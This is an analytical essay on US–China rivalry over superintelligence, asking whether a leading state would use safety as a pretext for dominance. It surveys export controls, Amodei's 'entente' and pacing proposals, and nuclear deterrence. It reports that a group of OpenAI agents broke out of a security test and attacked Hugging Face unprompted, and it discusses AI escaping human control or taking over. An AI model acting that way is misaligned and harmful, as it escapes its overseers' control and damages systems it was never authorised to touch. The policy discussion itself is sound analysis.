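# Would the first state with superintelligence use safety as a pretext? Trust between states and the control of advanced AI

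## What the question asks

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans at almost all mental work. Nobody has built it yet, but companies in the United States and China are moving towards it, and governments have begun to argue over who should have it. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and urged the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

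The question is whether the first state to control superintelligence can be trusted to use it to protect everyone, or whether it will pursue national advantage and call that safety.

### The terms

Many of the proposals in this debate concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires AGI to match the most competent humans, and suggests that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Superintelligence could come soon after AGI, because AI that is good at AI research can help build a better successor, which can then do the same.

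The "first state" is the first state to control superintelligence, whether or not it built the system. Private companies do most of the leading work, and a government could become the first state by taking control of one of them. The term applies only if a state can control the system. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligent system might escape human control altogether, and then the motives of the state that built it would hardly matter.

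A lead matters most if it is decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when its "technological and other advantages" are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes this definition and finds the same idea under other names in the writing of people who want the United States to win: Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage".

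Mateusz also pulls apart four claims that advocates of racing tend to leave bundled:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good if the United States were the one to get it.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Racing for it remains the best bet even after rivals react.

The question of trust is mostly about whether dominance by the United States, or by any other state that might develop superintelligence first, would be good. Experts disagree about whether a lead in AI would bring dominance, but that is a separate question.

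A custodian is a state or body that holds advanced AI and is expected to use it with regard for others. Companies could also be custodians, and people distrust them as well as governments. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who believes that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone. "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that," Liu writes. Americans who want their country to stay ahead in AI have a similar distrust of China.

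### Sincere motives, mixed motives and pretexts

A pretext is a stated reason that does not motivate the state and would not by itself explain its actions. Many cases fall between being honest about safety and lying about it, though people often argue as though a government must be doing one or the other.

Suppose a government bans beef from a rival country during an outbreak of cattle disease. If its motive is sincere, it wants to keep the disease out. It would impose the ban even at some cost to its own economy, and would lift it when the outbreak ends. If its motives are mixed, it wants both healthy herds and higher prices for its farmers. Either reason might have been enough, or it might have needed both. If disease is a pretext, the government wants the higher prices, so it finds grounds to keep the ban after the outbreak ends or extends it to products that cannot carry the disease.

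While the outbreak lasts, the ban keeps infected meat out in all three cases, so a measure can serve national advantage and still reduce danger. The same is true of export controls, which are government limits on selling or supplying a technology abroad. If holding back Chinese AI gave researchers more time to make the technology safe, controls on chips would reduce danger even if Washington cared only about staying ahead. If the controls drove both countries to hurry and cut corners, they would increase danger even if the officials who wrote them were sincere. Whether a government is acting selfishly is therefore a separate question from whether its policy makes AI safer.

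A state can also pursue advantage openly, without a pretext. US President Donald Trump, resisting calls for a slowdown that September, said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which expresses rivalry and makes no claim about safety. Amodei is also open in his essay about wanting to preserve an American lead, which he presents as part of what safety requires. The Global Times, a newspaper backed by the Chinese state, nevertheless alleged a pretext, claiming that the essay's real aim was to curb China's AI, as The Straits Times reported in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Both sides have a stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and the Chinese government wants those developers to have the chips.

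A state's motive is hard to judge because safety and advantage often call for the same act. A frightened state would cut off a rival's chips, and so would an ambitious one, so the act alone is weak evidence of motive. Describing the view from Beijing to ABC News, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety while it restricts China's access to computing power. Cases where safety and advantage call for different acts are better evidence. A state that slows its own companies, or lets outsiders inspect them, gives up something that a purely ambitious state would want to keep.

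### Why good intentions may not be enough

Even a state with sincere motives would have trouble convincing others that it was sincere. Three ideas from the study of international relations explain why.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which then responds in kind. For example, if a state builds missile defences to protect its cities, its rival becomes less able to retaliate and so less able to deter an attack. The rival then builds more missiles, and neither side ends up safer.

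Rendall and colleagues think that superintelligence could set off an especially intense dilemma of this kind, because even the possibility that the first to reach it could take over the world gives everyone else a reason to hurry. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. In a crisis, even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to act.

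The commitment problem is the difficulty of making a believable promise when one will later have the power and a motive to break it. Suppose a government offers rebels an amnesty if they hand in their weapons. Once they disarm, little stops the government from arresting them, so they may fight on even though both sides would prefer the deal.

A state close to superintelligence would face this problem in an extreme form. It could sincerely promise to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, but if it then gained a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could make it keep that promise. A later government could also inherit the power without sharing the original intention. However, Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might enable countries to make binding commitments and might help to monitor arms control agreements. That would help most if it came before any one state had pulled far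 ahead.

A costly signal is an act that gives evidence of a state's intentions because a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating it. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, so withdrawing them was better evidence of peaceful aims than a speech alone.

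A comparable signal from a state ahead in AI would have to put some of its lead at risk. Publishing safety principles risks almost nothing, so an ambitious state could do it as easily as a cautious one. Opening its computing centres to a rival's inspectors would risk much more, so even a state with honest intentions might hesitate.

### How near it is, and who leads

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Some forecasters now estimate the remaining time in months.

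On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts for advanced AI sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best human team with no AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. That would be well past AGI and close to superintelligence. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

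METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did more than anything else to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR evaluates AI models, and Anthropic had given it extensive access. By their account, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under their most aggressive earlier model, an effect that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

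Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further with the same evidence, calculating that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Later in November, METR published a broader study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

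Outsiders cannot check the most important part of this evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other AI developers. This is a small example of the problem with motives, because the same redactions could both slow a dangerous race and protect a company's commercial lead.

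*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) directly disputes such forecasts, comparing projections with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, projections based on METR's benchmark implied tasks 33 times as long as those AI could complete in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts that extend the benchmark trend. It applies less to the AI Futures update, which relies mainly on the estimated speed-up at Anthropic, because AI can make research much faster while still failing at many long tasks.

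*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a range of forecasts. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many others remain sceptical of such dates. If the shorter forecasts are right, the governments now in office in Washington and Beijing would face the question with roughly the level of trust they have today.

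The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, although ABC News reported in September that by some measures they were just as capable. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the numerical files that make up the model so anyone can download and run it. American companies are trying to build the most capable models, using the best chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, while China is seeking wide adoption of cheaper, open models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

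A lead of months might not last. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and might even steal the model. It is also unclear how far China is competing. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, though an overt American push to do so could change that.

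### Four positions

Supporters of a democratic lead want the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first and use their advantage to protect others and shape the rules. Those who hold the pretext thesis expect the first state to pursue national advantage and describe it as safety. Advocates of a joint project want several states to build and control the technology together, so that none of them holds it alone. Others want limits that bind every state, backed by verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the rest are keeping an agreement.

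Some of these positions are compatible. The pretext thesis is a prediction about how a state would behave, while the others are proposals about what to do. Someone who accepts the prediction could still support a joint project or common limits. Even a supporter of a democratic lead could accept part of the prediction and argue that a self-interested democracy would still be a better custodian than the alternative.

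## The case for a lead held by democracies

Supporters of a democratic lead argue that superintelligence is coming and that some state will control it first. If that state is an autocracy, its rulers could use the technology to crush dissent at home and conquer other countries. Supporters conclude that democracies should develop it first, with enough of a lead to slow down when safety requires it. Once nobody can catch up, democracies can offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

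Leopold Aschenbrenner laid out this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei made a similar case that October and has revised it several times since. His company would profit from some of the restrictions he recommends.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the likely result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers at best, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a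 technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Against China or Russia, a state with superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks it probably could, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. These are forecasts, and no historical case supports them.

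He thinks the United States could lose its lead. In the decade before he wrote, China added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has, so it might be able to build bigger data centres. It could also steal American labs' inventions, because the labs guarded their secrets so badly.

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or turn on them. An autocracy that gets superintelligence first could replace them with robots that always obey. Aschenbrenner writes that there would then be "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions", and that a dictatorship could last indefinitely. He says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and a free society can discover that it was wrong and change course. He also admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend, and that they might behave responsibly. The argument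 therefore holds even if they mean well, as long as their mistakes, or their successors' mistakes, would be harder to undo than a democracy's.

A lead also matters for safety. With a lead of two months, Aschenbrenner expects the United States to rush from human-level AI to superintelligence without pausing to check that the systems are under control. With two years, he thinks it could use part of the lead to make AI safer, for example by waiting six months at the most dangerous stage or by moving much of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe.

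He thinks an early treaty would fail because states would have too much to gain by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would not have changed the balance. A secret AI programme could overturn the balance if a lead of a few months is decisive. He would therefore wait until it is clear that the United States will win the race, and "that's when we offer a deal to China and other adversaries". The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. The adversaries would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI because they would have no better option. His model is the agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which he describes as "ultimately underwritten by American military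 power".

### From an "entente" to chip controls

Amodei proposed his version in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine, science and prosperity. He called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries and would reward cooperation with a share in the benefits of AI. It would extend this offer to more and more countries, much as the United States had offered civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace. Eventually, he argued, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off accepting the bargain than competing.

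Unlike in Aschenbrenner's bargain, the coalition would share benefits as it grew, without waiting for victory, and in return would ask countries to support its strategy of promoting democracy. A government that would happily accept safety rules might still refuse to support that strategy.

In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, made the argument to the incoming administration in The Wall Street Journal. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) called for strong export controls and argued that the new government could secure a "historic advantage" for the United States and other free countries. In a document supporting the controls, Anthropic predicted that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage".

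Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Jordan Schneider asked Amodei in an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk how he reconciled his long-standing worry about racing with a policy of staying ahead. Amodei answered that a close race is the most dangerous kind because neither side can risk slowing down. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on safety. He favoured export controls because staying ahead by holding a rival back creates more time for caution, whereas speeding up uses that time. He allowed that the approach might prove futile.

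He was also sceptical about agreements with China, because no authority can bind both governments the way a law can bind every American company. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, which would be worthwhile, but that only overwhelming evidence of danger would persuade two rival powers to stop. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was describing export controls as one of several measures that had kept options open but were "not enough".

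### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) presents the argument as two scenarios and a list of requests to the US government. Anthropic expects AI systems with transformative effects by 2028, equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center".

In the scenario Anthropic prefers, the United States has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so abilities that appear in the United States in 2028 reach China in 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to set rules for AI, and most of the world runs on American systems. In the other scenario, the controls still have gaps and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap, adequate AI to much of the world. Companies on both sides feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and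 governments hesitate to regulate.

Anthropic judged in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that computing power can extend that lead to a year or two. It cites an analysis which found that China's Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that under stricter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

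Chinese developers have stayed close partly by getting around the controls. They smuggle chips and rent computing power in foreign data centres, and American rules on chip sales do not cover renting. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. It asks the government to close the gaps in the chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI.

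The gap in computing power is much better documented than the lead it would produce. Anthropic does not show how many months of lead a given advantage in chips would provide. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders with far less computing power, which Anthropic attributes to both their talent and loopholes in export controls. If talent matters more than Anthropic thinks, tighter controls would extend the lead by less than it expects.

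Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", so it is unclear when the leader would start to hold back. Aschenbrenner's deal comes once victory is certain, but an ongoing contest has no such moment. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028 and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on "AI governance, strategic competition, and trade". Only the first of these is plainly about safety. A country that built a lead for the sake of caution could also use it for ordinary bargaining, and nothing in the plan would prevent that.

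### Slowing down while staying ahead

In January 2026, Amodei still thought it was impossible to slow AI because autocracies would carry on regardless (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*). He changed his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a security test and attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

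He called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
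2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they would need help from governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

China limits the second step. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei argues in his essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, or those projects will overtake them. Suppose American companies are 12 months from some dangerous level of capability and Chinese companies are 18 months from it. The Americans can take up to six extra months for safety work without falling behind. If chip controls delay the Chinese companies by another year, the Americans can take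 up to 18 extra months. If China steals the finished model, the Americans have no time to spare.

Export controls therefore make it possible to slow down without losing the lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei wanted the US government to ban sales of powerful chips to China, withhold chipmaking machines, pursue smugglers and stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. He expected the measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He also accepted that a worldwide slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation.

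The plan asks China to cooperate while the United States holds it back, and Beijing quickly rejected the plan. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer expects China's position to shift if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China would then negotiate out of fear, and the size of the American lead might matter little.

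In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators in. The law would also pace progress in general and set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. Amodei still wanted to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praised a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents. He called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

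Critics often say that regulation would hand the lead to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The essay backs three export-control bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. In December Amodei said he would support a pause if it were verifiable and global, including China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

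The plan works only if the leader gives up some of its lead for safety. The United States already leads by some months, so it could have begun doing so. In September, however, Leicht noted that Trump was not interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. The White House has since endorsed steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators. This is some progress, but using evaluators alone gives up little of the country's lead.

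### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic gains commercially from some of the controls it asks for. Chip restrictions hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation makes its models harder to copy, and promoting American AI abroad expands its market. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom Stan quotes, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The American critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public.

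Pacing could also suit Anthropic. If every company slows down together, the leader stays ahead. Amodei counts it as a benefit that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up "commercial advantage" or the United States to give up its lead. But outside evaluators could embarrass the company, and a binding speed limit would restrict it sooner than it would most of its competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who supports the export-control bills, thinks it does so in some cases but not others.

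### The promise outsiders would have to trust

The United States could carry out much of this plan, including restricting chips, protecting its labs and slowing its own companies, even if other countries didn't trust its motives. Trust becomes necessary at the end, when the leader promises to share the benefits and restrain itself. Other countries would have to accept limits on their own AI in return for that promise, and by then the leader would be strong enough to break it.

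Aschenbrenner warns that superintelligence would let its owners crush opposition and impose their plan on humanity, and he thinks it would be "difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power". He hopes the American constitutional tradition will hold. But that tradition divides power only inside the United States and gives people in China or Brazil no vote, and Aschenbrenner describes no outside body that could make the United States keep the deal.

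The entente does a little better here because it would share benefits from the start. A country that had received medicines and computing power for several years could judge the entente by its record. But the entente would have built that record while it needed other countries' support, and it might behave differently once it had no rivals.

Outsiders would also learn little from pacing about what would happen afterwards. Evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI could confirm that the companies were testing their models carefully, but they could not tell Beijing what Washington would do with the finished system. Because democracies would slow down only as far as their lead allowed, doing so would never put them behind. Even a government that meant to dominate the world could accept those terms, so accepting them would be weak evidence of good intentions.

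The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a coalition claiming democratic legitimacy undermines that claim when it designs rules to exclude others. Countries that had no part in writing the rules are also less likely to cooperate with them. A defender of such a coalition could answer that a small group can act sooner than the whole world, and that outsiders would benefit from safer AI even if they had no say in it. This answer is fair for safety standards but weaker for the terms on which the winner shares its power.

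### Objections and replies

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente within weeks of Amodei's essay, in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He argued that the world was closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If that is so, the first country to build superintelligence could not use it as a weapon, because neither that country nor any other could control it. Tegmark called the competition to build it first a "suicide race". He wanted the United States and China each to ban AI they could not control, out of self-interest, while continuing to develop AI as a tool.

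Amodei replies that the lead is meant to provide time to solve this problem. In Part 2, he argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, that the right choices can make it very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low.

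By Amodei's own figures, the timing is tight. He believes that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two", but he also thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In May, Anthropic put that lead at several months or more. Unless China agreed to slow down too, the United States could slow down for as long as he wants only if export controls lengthened the lead to something like the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's preferred scenario. If the controls fail, or if AI develops too quickly for them to take effect, Tegmark's objection remains largely unanswered.

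*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. A government races because it believes superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over others. Its rival can see this too, and may prefer sabotage or war to submission. The race also pushes the leader to cut corners on safety. If the leader wins and keeps control of the superintelligence, a few officials hold power that courts and elections can't easily check, which endangers the democracy at home that the race was meant to protect.

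They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race if it is confident that the other will hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even if it knew that the other was keeping the agreement. Aschenbrenner in effect sees a prisoner's dilemma, since he thinks the temptation to break out of an agreement would be too strong. Which view is right depends largely on whether each side could detect cheating in time to respond.

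Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to strike first, and his deal is meant partly to prevent "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort. But the offer would come once American victory was clear, and the temptation to attack would be strongest shortly before that. Bauschard writes that China could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window", and cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were nearing AGI. An earlier offer would be more useful, but the United States would have to make it while China could still hope to win.

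Anthropic describes the contest as endless. A rival that expects to remain in it has less reason to risk everything, which makes war less likely. An endless contest also weakens the case for racing, because coming first matters less if a state can survive coming second.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that AI could escape human control, that fear could set off a war, and that the winner could take over the world. A longer lead gives the leader more time to keep AI under control, which is the benefit Aschenbrenner and Amodei emphasise. But it also gives the rival more reason to strike while it still can, and makes it easier for the leader to dominate everyone else. A longer lead is therefore safer overall only if the first effect outweighs the other two, which depends partly on how the leader would behave after winning.

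Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while seeming to assume that AI in Chinese hands would remain an obedient weapon. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that even if they kept it they could "militarily dominate democracies". A better objection is Bauschard's question about what a lead consists of. China could be behind in the most capable models and still ahead in robots, factories or the everyday use of AI, so a lead in models would not translate directly into power.

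China may not be in the same race as the United States. Some Chinese companies talk about reaching AGI, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, but the spending gap is large. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four biggest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China would make an enormous effort once it understood what was at stake. If he is right, the United States needs its lead before that happens. But Rendall and colleagues think an open American push might itself draw China in, in which case the policy would help create the rival it was meant to guard against.

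## The case that safety would be a cover for dominance

A long lead makes the world safer only if the leader behaves well after it wins. People who hold the pretext thesis expect the opposite: the first state would pursue national advantage and describe it as safety. Nobody can test that prediction yet, but it rests on four premises that are open to examination now:

1. A lead in superintelligence would give a state real power over others.
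2. States in a rivalry use such power when they have it.
3. A state cannot bind its later self, so a promise it makes before winning may mean little afterwards.
4. "No one else may build this, for safety" is what a sincere leader and a self-serving leader would both say.

The thesis depends on all four claims. A state without much power could not abuse it, a restrained or bound state would not abuse it, and outsiders could safely trust a sincere leader if they could recognise one.

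### How much power a lead would bring

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals even though their nuclear deterrents still worked. It might have a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or far better drones. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize those deterrents, for example by finding every submarine that carries nuclear missiles, and its rivals would then depend on its goodwill.

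In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that any state could get a strategic monopoly. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, truck-mounted launchers, airborne bombers and buried stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not fully rehearse them. Greater intelligence would not always help, because some information is out of reach. For example, no machine can know in advance which line of attack a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

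Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because the other side can change how it delivers its bombs. It could add decoys, leave weapons on the seabed, or smuggle small devices into cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because American missile defences worried it.

Nuclear weapons let a weak state hurt a strong one without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares wars between great powers before the bomb to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A state fighting for its survival would usually accept more risk than a state trying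 to dominate it.

This argument is strong if AI is just a much better version of existing tools, but weaker if AI uses methods nobody can foresee. Fearon admits he is not sure what could be done against AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Governments might also run out of time, since they might need years to hide weapons and rebuild communications, while AI might advance from human level to superintelligence in months.

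Fearon's argument also applies only to the nine states that have nuclear weapons. He accepts that advanced AI could help the state that owns it take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one with them. The difference between subnuclear dominance and a strategic monopoly would hardly matter to Brazil or Indonesia, which have no nuclear weapons.

A state might also gain control without fighting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes any attempt at world domination, asks whether an extraordinarily persuasive AI could achieve such domination. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could get huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead.

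Economic growth is a more developed proposal. Tom Davidson explores it in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more robots and AI workers, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth might then get faster as an economy got bigger. Davidson's simple model is

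Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed. Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another. By the time the larger country has grown tenfold, the smaller one has not quite doubled, and the gap has widened from 2 to 1 to 11 to 1.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded with one another. To do that, it would need to start with more than half. Davidson thinks it might reach that share, because if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, roughly as Britain's did during the industrial revolution, its share would be about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

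Davidson sees the spread of technology as a bigger obstacle. Copying an invention is easier than making one, and American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad. German workers, for example, might use an American system's instructions to build better robots in German factories. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that would make both Americans and foreigners richer. Davidson thinks many Americans would find such a ban unappealing, though a small group that had seized power might impose it anyway. Still, he considers it most likely that the United States and its allies would outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the existing controls on AI chips.

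Supporters of a democratic lead already recommend tighter chip controls for the sake of safety. A coalition could therefore become economically dominant by following a safety policy for long enough. It would not have to attack anyone, and it might never visibly change its aim.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a leader could use its lead more directly, by stopping every other AI programme by force and so making its position permanent. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, notes that a state that had built AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage. Wrecking a country's data centres would be far easier than conquering it, but the effect could still be severe. A ban on other countries' superintelligence would restrict their ability to invent, unlike the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which restricts a means of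 destruction.

A lead might bring less power than any of these scenarios suggest, because new technology takes time to use. In an essay for the think tank CNAS (2021), Paul Scharre argues that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Countries gain power from such technologies by adopting them across many industries. Fearon similarly argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions by people who will disagree.

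Spying could also shorten the lead. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think it would make any advantage short-lived. But a commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that people leak and spy at a human pace, so a country whose AI was improving itself could be far ahead again by the time a rival had copied its last advance. That argument fails if spies steal the AI model itself, because the rival would then have its own automated researcher.

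Even a state with a lasting lead may not be able to make others obey. Mateusz points out in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. On North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, a small group with stone-age technology has mostly resisted contact with outsiders, often violently. Modern states could overwhelm the islanders but would find doing so morally unacceptable.

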